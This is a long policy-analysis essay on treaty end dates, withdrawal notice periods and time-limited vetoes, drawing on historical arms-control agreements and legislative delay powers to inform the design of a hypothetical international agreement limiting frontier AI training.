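*The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2009) introduces a project in which one set of coders judged which problems the states were facing, while another set answered more than 500 questions about how the agreement worked. This separation matters for studying time limits because a coder who already knew that an agreement ended after five years might infer that its future had looked uncertain.

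The typical agreement in the sample used in *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2016) has a limited term. Just over half of the environmental agreements and over 80 percent of the economic ones have limited terms, while many human rights agreements run indefinitely.

Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, a chapter of the same book, found withdrawal clauses in 70 percent of the agreements and escape clauses in 19 percent. Escape clauses are much rarer than limited terms. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent, have no limited term, no withdrawal clause and no escape clause, so an AI treaty that bound its members forever with no exit would be unusual.

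These figures do not count time-limited vetoes, but they suggest a difficulty with them, because only about half of the agreements have any provision for resolving disputes. Some of those provisions only encourage friendly negotiations, while others require the parties to accept a ruling. If B claims that A has changed its plans enough to justify a second six-month block, A will need somebody who can rule on the claim.

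The sample also supports Koremenos's learning model, which predicts that states choose limited terms when they are unsure how an agreement will work out. Coders marked uncertainty as high if shocks could substantially change who gained from the agreement, or if it was very unclear how the agreement would work in practice. They marked it as high for 60 percent of the agreements. Across all four issue areas, Koremenos found that uncertainty made a limited term more likely, and described the statistical support as strong.

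An AI agreement would easily meet both parts of the test, so if governments behave as they have in the past, they will probably want an end date. The statistics are weaker evidence of their reasons. Agreements on coffee or sugar face sudden price changes, but they also usually belong to a field where limited terms are customary, so some of the association may reflect habit in trade negotiations as well as a fresh calculation each time.

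### How much warning states must give

A withdrawal clause usually sets a notice period. Using figures from Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010), Finke places the four months recommended for an AI agreement at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements. About 24 of the 86 therefore let a state leave in four months or less, and the rest require longer notice. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months, which is relatively short.

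Treaties differ widely in how long they bind a state that has decided to leave. A country can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time. Members of the Paris Agreement on climate change could not give notice of withdrawal in its first three years, and then had to wait another year after giving notice. The Energy Charter Treaty goes on protecting existing investments for 20 years after a state has left. Huikuri and Shim (2025) observe in *Balancing International Commitments and Democratic Accountability* that bilateral investment treaties also vary considerably in this respect.

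*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out what withdrawal clauses should do in theory. The right to leave works as insurance, so hesitant states are more willing to join. A long notice period reassures the other states that nobody can suddenly withdraw to take advantage of them.

The notice period also limits how long a veto can last. Suppose B blocks A's training run for six months, and the treaty lets a party leave on four months' notice. A can announce its withdrawal on the day B objects and start the run two months before the block was due to end. If the notice period is twelve months, A gains nothing by leaving. At least a quarter of the agreements in the sample would let a party escape a six-month veto in this way, so copying their exit clauses would weaken the veto.

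### What happens when the term ends

There seems to be no count of how often limited-term treaties are renewed, replaced or left to lapse. Koremenos writes that many of these treaties are followed by another limited agreement or a series of them, but gives no rate.

In two cases, states kept cooperating even though each agreement expired. The United States and Taiwan concluded four agreements on farm surpluses in about a decade, the last in 1967. The first covered cotton, dairy products, tobacco and inedible tallow, but some of the later ones dropped tobacco and tallow. The total value rose, fell and rose again, and the fourth agreement added delivery periods and limits on quantities. Coffee exporters and importers likewise revised the quotas in their agreements in 1968, 1976 and 1983.

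The coffee agreements ended for good after about 25 years. Koremenos counts this as a success, arguing that they were no longer needed once prices had risen and steadied and the Cold War reason for American support had gone.

Julian Nyarko, a legal scholar, compared American treaties with executive agreements, which presidents conclude without the Senate's two-thirds approval. He found that treaties stayed longer on the government's list of agreements in force, and concluded that they were the more serious commitment. Koremenos objects that Nyarko counted an agreement as a failure when it ended on the date its parties had chosen. Among the 76 agreements in her sample that included the United States, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have a limited term and much more likely to deal with uncertain matters.

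### Why survival rates mislead

A researcher could avoid Nyarko's problem by checking whether the states still cooperate after 20 years, under the old text or a new one. The comparison can still mislead, because states choose limited terms where they already expect trouble.

In a hypothetical set of 200 agreements, half cover calm subjects and half cover volatile ones. A limited term would raise the chance of lasting cooperation by ten percentage points in both groups. States include such a term in 10 of the calm agreements and 90 of the volatile ones.

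| Invented example | Indefinite term: still cooperating | Limited term: still cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Calm subjects | 72 of 90 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Volatile subjects | 3 of 10 (30%) | 36 of 90 (40%) |
| All agreements | 75 of 100 (75%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |

The clause helps in both groups, yet the totals make it look very harmful. Totals can also make the clause look more helpful than it is. If wary states refuse to sign anything that soon expires, the time-limited agreements that exist will be between states that trust each other, and the clause will appear to produce results that come from their trust.

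COIL's coders reduced this problem by recording how uncertain each situation was, but only as high or low. Two highly uncertain agreements, such as a treaty on coffee quotas and one on frontier AI, would be coded the same even though they can face very different risks.

Treaty parties choose their own terms, so agreements with end dates may differ from others in ways that also affect how long they last. Experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decides which students get a veto. Outside the laboratory, the closest equivalent is a change imposed on the bargainers, like the new fallback for Oregon's school budgets. Such changes are hard to find in treaties because the parties write their own defaults. Until someone finds one, the fact that agreements with end dates break down more often does not show that removing the end date would make an AI agreement last.

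## Arms agreements with an end date

Five arms agreements, the first from 1899 and the last from 2010, show what governments do as an end date approaches, whereas treaty statistics show only how often they choose one. Four of the agreements had an end date, and the fifth had a date on which the parties had to decide how long it would last. They are worth comparing because they differ in what happened by default at expiry and in how they could be renewed, but five cases cannot show how often such agreements succeed. None gave a single state a time-limited veto.

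### The Hague balloon declarations

Before the first Hague Peace Conference, in 1899, Russia proposed a ban on dropping explosives from balloons. According to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, armies had used balloons only on a small scale, but people speculated widely about how aircraft would be used in war. The delegates first leaned towards a permanent ban, but William Crozier, an American army captain, persuaded them to limit it to five years. He argued that explosives could not yet be dropped accurately from balloons. A later machine might hit a precise target and so shorten a war, he said, and governments should not forbid its use in advance.

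The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* gives the five years as 4 September 1900 to 4 September 1905. The declaration had no renewal rule, so the ban lapsed by default. The ban was also weak while it lasted because, under the text in Dipublico's *Declaration IV1 to Prohibit for the Term of Five Years the Launching*, it applied only in wars between its parties and stopped applying as soon as an outside state joined either side.

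Nobody renewed the ban in time. When governments met at The Hague again in 1907, they agreed on a successor, the *Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1915), which states that the first had expired. It took effect only on 27 November 1909, so there was no ban for just over four years. The new ban was to last until the close of the third Peace Conference instead of for a set number of years. Governments expected to hold that conference around 1915, but the First World War intervened and it never met, so the ban never expired. lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907* (1907) still lists it as in force.

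The second declaration restrained almost nobody. Britain, which had not joined the first in 1899, deposited its ratification in November 1909 (FCDO, *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons*, 1910), but France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not sign. Italian airmen dropped bombs in Libya in 1911, and both sides bombed cities in the First World War.

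The most likely reason is that governments had learned more about aircraft. France and Germany had working airships by 1907, so a ban that had required no sacrifice from them in 1899 now seemed to require a large one. In Koremenos's model, states choose short terms so they can learn and then renegotiate. Here, what several states learned made them unwilling to sign again.

The 1907 text also shows the risk of making a restriction's end depend on an event. If an AI treaty limited training until a review conference closed, any state that could block the conference could keep the limit in place. Drafters could avoid this by adding a calendar date on which the limit ends even if the conference has not met.

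### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922, the British Empire, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of capital ships (essentially battleships), and Japan could have 315,000. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons.

Article XXIII, in the official British print (FCDO, 1924), set a first term that ended on 31 December 1936. If no party had given notice of termination two years before that date, the treaty would continue until two years after one did. One party's notice ended the treaty for all five. They all had to meet within a year of any such notice, which gave them a chance to negotiate a replacement while the old limits still held.

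Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the cutoff. The treaty had taken effect on 17 August 1923, so it had been in force for a little over 11 years when Japan gave notice and for about 13 years and four months when it ended. The two-year notice period ran within the first term. Finke places the notice "at the end of the 24-year period" and describes the first term as a minimum of about 14 years after which a party could give notice, but the treaty's dates rule this out.

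The correction affects Finke's recommendation to leave a withdrawal clause out of an AI agreement if no outside state could realistically develop frontier AI. Finke bases this partly on the Washington treaty's relative success. But any one party could end that treaty for everybody, which is stronger than a withdrawal clause, and one party did so. The treaty is better evidence that a limit can work for a decade despite an easy exit.

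Japan objected mainly to the ratio. In a note delivered with the notice, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that his government wanted to abolish the ratio system and had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but they had all declined. He also denied that Japan planned to enlarge its navy. Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, replied publicly that the limits still bound everyone until the end of 1936, which left two years to negotiate. But in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Hull (1934) rejected Japan's main demand. He thought countries with different defensive needs should have equal security, which did not mean equal fleets.

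The five powers met in London in December 1935. Japan proposed a "common upper limit" on tonnage for every navy. At the old ceilings, this would have let Japan add 210,000 tons, or six battleships of the largest permitted size. Davis, speaking for the United States, refused (Davis 1936), and the Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January. According to Senate testimony reproduced on ibiblio, only Britain and the United States were willing to sign a new treaty that continued the existing limits and ratios.

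Neither side feared being without a treaty enough to give way. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders were convinced they would win any arms race with Japan. Britain, France and the United States then signed a weaker treaty that capped the size of ships and guns but not the number of ships. An "escalator clause" let them exceed the caps if a state outside the treaty did.

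By then, all three main navies were preparing for 1937. Japan had built nearly everything the treaty allowed while the United States had not, so the Japanese fleet had reached about 80 percent of American tonnage instead of 60. In the spring of 1934, Congress authorised President Roosevelt to build up to the treaty limits. That autumn, before the notice, Japanese designers began work on the battleship *Yamato*, which would be nearly twice the permitted weight. Saito's assurance about Japan's plans was therefore misleading at best.

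The three navies also kept old ships. A related treaty of 1930 required them to dispose of some by the end of 1936, but its Article 21 let a party exceed the limits if it thought other countries' shipbuilding threatened its security. Britain invoked the article to keep five cruisers, and Japan told the United States it would keep one in response. In December 1936, the US State Department accepted that Japan could also keep extra submarines if it invoked the same article. The limits on building new battleships ended on 31 December, and Britain laid down two the next day.

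### The SALT I Interim Agreement

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced two agreements in 1972. One was a permanent treaty on missile defences. The other, the Interim Agreement, was a five-year freeze on the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I (Interim Agreement)*, 2022).

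The agreement entered into force on 3 October 1972, according to the US State Department's *Limitation of strategic offensive arms, interim agreement and protocol* (1972), so it was due to expire on 3 October 1977. Under Article VIII of *SALT I* (1972), it could end sooner only if the two governments replaced it with a fuller agreement or one withdrew. It had no renewal procedure, and the freeze would lapse by default.

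The freeze favoured the Soviet Union, allowing it about 2,350 launchers to the Americans' 1,700. The United States accepted this partly because it had more bombers and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile, neither of which the agreement limited. The short term also made the numbers easier to accept, since they were not yet final. Article VII also provided that the freeze would not prejudice the terms of a later agreement. State B could ask for a similar clause about its vetoes.

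The successor agreement was late. In 1974, President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed in outline to limit each side to 2,400 missiles and bombers, but the talks then stalled. President Carter sought much deeper cuts in March 1977 and failed, according to *SALT Treaties*, because he had abandoned the earlier basis for agreement.

Days before the Interim Agreement expired, the two governments separately announced that they would do nothing inconsistent with it while the talks continued, as long as the other did the same. They signed no extension, and the Carter administration treated its announcement as a statement of policy that did not need approval from Congress.

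The two sides kept to their announcements surprisingly well. They signed the successor, SALT II, in June 1979, about 20 months after the Interim Agreement expired. The Senate never approved it, but both governments said they would broadly respect its limits. To stay within them, the Soviet Union retired older missile submarines as new ones entered service, and in 1985 President Reagan had an American submarine dismantled. The arrangement lasted until 1986, about nine years after the expiry, when Reagan abandoned the SALT limits, citing Soviet violations.

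Restraint lasted partly because each side gave up little by it. *SALT Treaties* describes the limits as modest, and both sides could keep adding warheads to their existing missiles. Each could also count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, so neither had to rely on the other's promise. A state that built more launchers would have gained little and given its rival an excuse to do the same. In terms of the earlier calculation, *g* was small and *c* was large, so the lapse of the legal obligation made little difference.

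Restraint on AI training would probably lack both advantages, because a larger run could be very valuable and satellite images can show a data centre but not what its chips are computing.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The treaty took effect in March 1970 with a first term of 25 years, a limit America's European allies had insisted on.

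Under its unusual renewal rule, the parties had to hold a conference after 25 years and decide, by a majority of all parties, whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. They could not vote to end it. The text did not specify what would happen if no option won a majority, and lawyers disagreed about whether the treaty would then have lapsed or continued until the parties decided.

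The conference met in New York in April and May 1995. The treaty had 178 parties, so a proposal needed 90 votes to pass. Blocking one would take 89 states, whereas under consensus a single state could have done it. The United States and its allies wanted an indefinite extension. Several non-aligned governments, including Indonesia's, preferred renewable 25-year periods, because the nuclear powers would then have to show progress on disarmament at each renewal.

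Canada collected more than a hundred sponsors for an indefinite extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a majority of the parties. The supporters could have forced a vote and won, but they offered concessions instead. A narrow victory would have made the treaty permanent over the objections of dozens of governments, any of which could leave on three months' notice.

South Africa, which had recently dismantled its own nuclear weapons, proposed much of the compromise. The parties adopted a package without a vote on 11 May, a day before the conference ended:

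- the treaty would continue indefinitely;
- the parties would review it more thoroughly every five years;
- they accepted a set of principles, which included finishing a test-ban treaty by 1996 and starting talks on a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons;
- a separate resolution called for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, which Arab states had demanded because Israel was outside the treaty.

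The sceptical states permanently gave up their power over renewal in return for promises. Those promises have a poor record. The principles asked the nuclear powers to show the utmost restraint in testing, but China tested a weapon four days after the parties adopted them, and France resumed testing that September. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but its entry-into-force rule has kept it from taking effect. Talks on weapons material have not seriously begun, and the Middle East still has no nuclear-weapon-free zone.

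The end date produced a bargain, and the treaty survived. But the states that had used the approaching date as leverage could not use it again when the promises were not kept. If state B agrees to make a temporary AI limit permanent, or state A agrees to drop a planned end date, the agreeing state would do better to insist that the other side deliver its concessions before the decision takes effect.

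### New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two presidents signed it in 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. The treaty had a ten-year term, which the two governments could agree to extend by up to five years. After that, the limits would lapse by default.

Russia and the United States extended the treaty for the full period it allowed in February 2021, two days before it would have expired. Joe Biden had taken office as US president two weeks earlier. The two sides had to agree only on the number of years and were not negotiating changes to the limits.

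The treaty began to break down well before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. In February 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine, though he promised to respect the limits, as the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) recounts. Russia also stopped exchanging data on its forces. In 2025, Putin offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. This closely resembled the arrangement that had worked in 1977, but President Trump did not take it up, and New START expired on 5 February 2026.

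The United States objected to New START itself. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said that extending it would not have benefited the United States "even if we could have legally extended the treaty", according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). He considered a treaty with only one other nuclear power inappropriate because China was building up its arsenal and New START did not cover Russia's shorter-range weapons. Russia wants Britain and France included if China is. China wants the United States and Russia to make large cuts first, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

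Since the expiry, the two governments have mostly discussed holding talks. On the day of the expiry, they agreed to restore a high-level military channel that had been closed since 2021. The next day, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that both sides wanted negotiations as soon as possible. But when reporters asked him about a possible informal six-month extension of the limits, he said that any extension would have to be formal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

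No negotiations followed. *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed Washington's readiness to use its "breakaway" nuclear capability. He probably meant the stored warheads that the United States could load onto its existing missiles. By August, Moscow saw no point in making further proposals, according to a source in the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026; in English: "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"). In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). Three weeks later, Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, told the state news agency RIA Novosti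 that he did not see the necessary conditions for talks.

Trump, Putin and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no time frame and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day, according to Kommersant, Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal negotiations with the United States, with or without China, but conceded that three-way talks between the leaders might bring a detailed discussion closer.

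Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the two arsenals are still within the old limits. Without inspections or data exchanges, each government has to rely on its own intelligence about the other. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but not the warheads inside a missile.

### When a date produced a new bargain

The table compares what happened after each agreement's end date. For the balloon ban, it covers only the 1899 declaration, because the second declaration's end date never arrived.

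| Agreement | Default at expiry | New bargain by the date? | Restraint after the text ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon declaration of 1899 | The ban lapsed | No; signed two years late, without several major powers | Hardly tested before the 1907 successor |
| Washington Naval Treaty | The limits continued unless one party gave notice | Partly; a weaker treaty without Japan | Partly, among the signatories of the new treaty |
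| SALT I Interim Agreement | The freeze lapsed | No; 20 months late | Yes, for about nine years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Unclear; the options did not include ending it | Yes | The text did not end |
| New START | The limits lapsed | Yes in 2021, no in 2026 | Unclear |

The two clear successes, in 1995 and 2021, came within days of the deadline, much as the bargaining experiments would suggest. In both cases, the parties used an option already in the treaty and did not have to renegotiate the main obligations. The talks that failed or ran late were harder because the parties had to settle new limits and sometimes had to persuade a new state to accept them.

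The voting rule helped in 1995 because no single government could block the extension. Majority voting has no benefit in a treaty between two states, so it is probably more useful to include an option to extend in the text. For example, a treaty that limits training for five years might let the parties add two more by exchanging notes, so that the limit would not lapse immediately if they started negotiating a successor late.

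A default protects a restriction only if leaving the agreement is difficult or harmful to the state that leaves. In the model discussed earlier, a restriction that continues by default gives the state that likes it a strong bargaining position. The Washington treaty continued by default, but this gave the American and British governments little leverage in 1934, because Japan could end the treaty with a letter. Drafters who want an AI limit to continue by default therefore also have to look at the exit clause.

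### How states prepared for the end

Japan's rivals had a long warning before the first ship that broke the old limits could put to sea. The *Yamato* took about seven years from the first design work to entering service, and a battleship under construction is hard to hide completely. The two years' notice came on top of the building time.

Finke follows the same logic in recommending four months' notice for an AI agreement, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took four months. But states could build data centres while a limit on training was still in force, so the time between the end of the treaty and the first dangerous model could be much shorter than the four years it took to build the *Yamato*.

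Preparations also made it harder to renew the limits. Once the United States had started building up to its ceilings and Japan had started designing beyond them, each could cite the other's plans as a reason not to accept less. Hector Bywater, a British naval journalist, thought that Japan's walkout had made the American building programme inevitable, according to Papers Past's *The Withdrawal*. The next naval treaty, due to run until the end of 1942, provided for earlier renewal talks. Britain had to begin consultations in the last quarter of 1940 for a conference in 1941, according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand. By then the signatories were at war or preparing for it.

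States outside the agreements caused a different problem. The balloon declarations stopped applying as soon as a non-party entered the war, and the United States gave China's growing arsenal as its main reason for letting New START expire, though China had only a little over 600 warheads to the United States' more than 5,000. An AI agreement between the United States and China could meet the same objection at its first renewal if a third country had begun to catch up, even if it was still well behind.

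## Delays and exemptions granted to one party, and how they ended

None of those arms agreements lets one party delay another for a fixed time, as B does in the invented case, but such powers exist elsewhere. The House of Lords can delay a British law, a single European Union (EU) government can suspend a draft directive on criminal law, and the United Nations Security Council can postpone a trial at the International Criminal Court. Treaties on dangerous chemicals contain exemptions, which are similar but let a country postpone its own duty to stop using a substance. Those who benefit from a delay or an exemption often want more of it, so the history of these devices is evidence about what might happen in month seven.

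### The House of Lords

Until 1911, the unelected House of Lords could veto any bill that the elected House of Commons had passed. The Lords used this power against the budget of 1909, and after two general elections the Parliament Act 1911 removed most of it. The Lords could then delay an ordinary bill for up to two years, according to UK Parliament's *The Parliament Acts*. In 1949, a second Act cut the delay to about one year.

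Under UK Parliament's *Parliament Act 1911* (1911), as amended, a bill can now become law without the Lords in five steps:

1. The Commons passes the bill and sends it to the Lords at least a month before the parliamentary session ends. A session usually lasts about a year.
2. The Lords do not pass it in a form that the Commons accepts.
3. The Commons passes the same bill in the next session, at least a year after the bill's second reading (its first main debate and vote) in the earlier session.
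4. The Lords again have at least a month, and again do not pass it.
5. The Speaker of the Commons certifies that both houses have gone through these steps, and the bill goes to the monarch for assent unless the Commons decides otherwise.

The Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts* puts the minimum delay at 13 months. This is counted from the bill's second reading in the Commons, so part of it passes before the Lords have seen the bill. The Lords can hold up a bill for at most one month if it only raises taxes or authorises spending. They kept their full veto over any bill that would extend the life of a parliament beyond five years, so a majority in the Commons cannot use the Acts to postpone an election.

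The Parliament Acts close two gaps that the invented treaty leaves open. The Lords cannot prolong the delay by refusing to vote, because a bill they have not passed by the end of the session counts as rejected. They also cannot start another delay by objecting to the same bill again, because their second rejection allows it to become law. If anyone disputes whether it is the same bill, the Speaker decides, and no court may question the Speaker's certificate.

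If the Commons rewrites the bill, the year starts again. The same rule in a treaty on training runs would be a problem for A, because a developer that has waited six months will probably want to use newer chips and better methods. The 1911 Act allows changes that the Speaker certifies as necessary because of the time that has passed. The treaty would need a similar exception, and someone both states trusted to apply it.

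Only seven bills have become law in this way, most recently the ban on hunting with dogs in 2004. In three other cases, the Lords agreed to a bill after the Commons brought it back for a second session. These figures understate the procedure's effect. According to the Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024), the Lords often back down in the first session because they know they will eventually lose, though nobody can say how often.

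The Lords could not stop the Commons from shortening their power of delay. They twice rejected the bill that cut it to one year, in June and September 1948, as UK Parliament recounts, but the Commons used the 1911 procedure to pass it anyway. Supporters of hunting later argued in court that this had been unlawful, but Britain's highest court rejected the argument in 2005. A state with a time-limited veto would face the same risk if the states it can delay were able to shorten the veto, though in most treaties they could not do so without its consent.

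### When a delay becomes a veto

A delay can still defeat a law that the other side has the power to pass. The Commons first passed a bill for Irish self-government under the new procedure in 1913, and it became law in September 1914. By then, opponents in Ulster had raised an armed force and the First World War had begun. Parliament suspended the law immediately, and it never took effect.

A more recent example is a bill to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales seek help to die. The Commons passed it in 2025 by 314 votes to 291 (Kenyon, 2026, *MPs plot to stop Lords from killing assisted dying bill*). Members of the Lords then proposed more than 1,200 amendments. LBC's *Over 100 peers say Lords ‘failed’ on assisted dying* reports that seven members had tabled or sponsored over 800 of them. The bill ran out of time in April 2026.

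Supporters brought the assisted dying bill back to the Commons, hoping to use the Parliament Act. On 11 September 2026, the Commons rejected it by 286 votes to 270, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.K. lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026). The Commons had backed the bill by a majority of 55 at the first vote and 23 at the second.

It is hard to tell how much of this the delay caused. Support was already falling before the bill reached the Lords, and Britain had since replaced Keir Starmer, who had voted for the bill twice, with Andy Burnham, who abstained, as prime minister. The sponsor was also an ordinary member of parliament who did not control the Commons timetable. England and Fox (2026) had pointed out in *The assisted dying bill* that nobody had ever used the Parliament Act for a bill of this kind and that it might need the government's help.

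Still, the delay gave opponents another chance, because the Act requires the Commons to vote for the same bill again. The block in the invented treaty differs if it lapses automatically, because A can then start its run in month seven without further approval. If A needed new approval from its own legislature or the treaty body, B could spend the six months seeking votes against the run. Some drafters may welcome this, since B's stated reason for the delay is that people should think again, as they did in the British case.

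### The EU's emergency brake

EU governments usually adopt directives on criminal law by a qualified majority, so a government can be outvoted on what counts as a crime or how its courts treat evidence. Articles 82 and 83 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union give it an "emergency brake". A government that thinks a draft directive would affect fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system can ask for the draft to go to the European Council, where the heads of state or government meet. Work on the draft stops in the meantime.

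The leaders have four months to reach a consensus. If they do, they send the draft back and work resumes. If they disagree, and at least nine states want to go ahead on the basis of the draft, those states can notify the EU institutions and proceed as a group. The EU calls this *enhanced cooperation*, and the resulting law binds only the states that take part. They would normally need the Council's permission, but after the brake the treaty treats that permission as granted.

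The four-month limit constrains the objecting government less than it seems to, because that government sits in the European Council and can prevent a consensus for as long as it likes. The other states' protection is their right to proceed without the objector, but if fewer than nine want to do so, the draft is not adopted. According to the glossary of EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a draft that cannot meet the objector's concerns is shelved or replaced by a new proposal.

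No government appears to have formally used the emergency brake since it became available in 2009, so there is no direct record of how a suspension ends. The nearest case is the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes fraud against the EU budget. Article 86 of the same treaty required unanimity to create the office, but allowed nine or more willing states to go ahead through a similar four-month procedure. In February 2017, the governments recorded that they were not unanimous. Their leaders failed to agree in March, and 16 states gave notice in April that they would proceed. Twenty took part when the regulation passed that October, and Sweden and Poland joined in 2024.

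The possibility that some governments will go ahead without the others is sometimes enough to secure agreement. Friends of Europe's *Defragmenting the Single Market through ‘Enhanced Cooperation’* credits it with persuading reluctant governments to agree to the European Arrest Warrant in 2002 and energy taxes in 2003. Both cases predate the emergency brake, and other pressures also contributed, especially on the warrant, which governments negotiated just after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Bottner (2022) notes that governments have used enhanced cooperation only a few times.

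This remedy works well for a prosecutor's office, since twenty states can run one without the others. It would not transfer easily to a block on A's training run, because B loses what it wanted to protect if A goes ahead without B. If B refuses to join a limit on training, the remaining states can adopt one among themselves, but it is worth much less to them when a leading developer is outside it.

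### Deferring a case at the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. Governments negotiating its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, worried that a prosecution might disrupt peace talks, so they discussed how the Security Council could delay the prosecution.

Under an early draft, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 1994, the court could not prosecute anyone over a situation that the Council was handling as a threat to peace unless the Council decided otherwise. Any one of the five permanent members could therefore have kept such a situation away from the court indefinitely by vetoing permission.

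In 1997 Singapore proposed reversing the rule in the 1994 draft, so that the court could proceed unless the Council asked it to stop. Article 16 of the final Statute keeps that idea. The Council can stop an investigation or prosecution for twelve months with a resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, its strongest legal power, and can renew the request in the same way, with no limit on the number of renewals. A resolution needs nine votes from the Council's 15 members and no veto. A single permanent member can therefore end a block by refusing to renew it, whereas under the 1994 draft it could have kept one in place. The Iran nuclear deal's snapback later shifted the burden of finding votes in a similar way.

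### The American immunity resolutions

The United States had not joined the International Criminal Court and wanted immunity for its soldiers on UN missions. On 30 June 2002, it vetoed the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia to put pressure on the other members of the Security Council. Twelve days later, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1422. In it, the Council asked the court, for twelve months from 1 July, not to pursue cases against personnel from countries outside the Rome Statute over their conduct in UN operations. The Council also said it intended to renew the request every year for as long as necessary.

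The first renewal, Resolution 1487 of June 2003, passed by 12 votes to none, with France, Germany and Syria abstaining. By spring 2004, news outlets had published photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, spoke out against another renewal. The United States could not find the nine votes it needed, so it withdrew its draft on 23 June and the immunity lapsed a week later.

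If the immunity had stayed in place until the Council voted to end it, the United States could have kept it by vetoing any such vote. The declared intention to renew it had no effect once there were too few votes to do so. This is probably the clearest example of a delay expiring by default even though a powerful state wanted to keep it.

The United States also sought protection outside the resolutions. From 2002 onwards, it persuaded about a hundred governments to sign bilateral agreements promising not to hand Americans over to the court, and Congress cut military aid to some countries that refused. In August 2003, it also obtained a Council resolution on Liberia that gave countries outside the Rome Statute exclusive jurisdiction over their own peacekeepers there, with no end date. The United States therefore had other protections in place before the authorisation ended, so it lost little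 when it lapsed. The court had also not opened any case that the two immunity resolutions would have stopped.

### Kenya's request

In 2013, Kenya's president, Uhuru Kenyatta, and his deputy, William Ruto, faced charges at the International Criminal Court over the violence that followed the 2007 election. Kenya and the African Union asked for a twelve-month deferral. They argued that the country needed its leaders at home after gunmen killed 67 people at a Nairobi shopping centre that September.

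The Council voted on 15 November. Seven members supported the request, none opposed it and eight abstained, leaving it two votes short of the nine it needed. Britain, France and the United States abstained, and none of them needed to use a veto. Any seven of the 15 members can defeat a deferral by not voting for it.

The cases against Kenya's leaders still ended without a verdict. Later that month, the court's member states changed its rules so that senior officials could ask to miss parts of their trials. The prosecutor dropped the charges against Kenyatta in December 2014, citing a lack of evidence and poor cooperation from the Kenyan government, and the judges ended Ruto's case in April 2016. Kenya failed to get an official one-year delay, but its government could still obstruct the cases in ways that didn't depend on a Council vote.

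### The Montreal Protocol's grace period

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out substances that damage the ozone layer. Developing countries that used little of these substances per person received a ten-year grace period for most of their early obligations. Industrialised countries had to stop producing and consuming methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil and stored crops, by 2005, apart from exempt uses. Developing countries had until 2015, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024).

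No developing country could extend its own grace period, because the treaty set the dates and only the parties together could change them. From 1991 a multilateral fund also helped these countries by paying much of the cost of switching to substitutes, which companies in richer countries had spent years testing by the time the deadlines arrived. Developing countries largely ended their use of chlorofluorocarbons, the best-known group of these chemicals, on schedule in 2010. Industrialised countries had brought their own deadline forward to 1996, which widened the gap to 14 years but did not delay the developing countries' deadline.

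A grace period is easier to end than B's block. When the parties settled the methyl bromide dates in 1997, developing countries knew they would have to stop using it in 2015, and their farmers could plan for that. Nobody had to decide in 2015 whether the original reason for the delay still applied.

### Critical uses of methyl bromide

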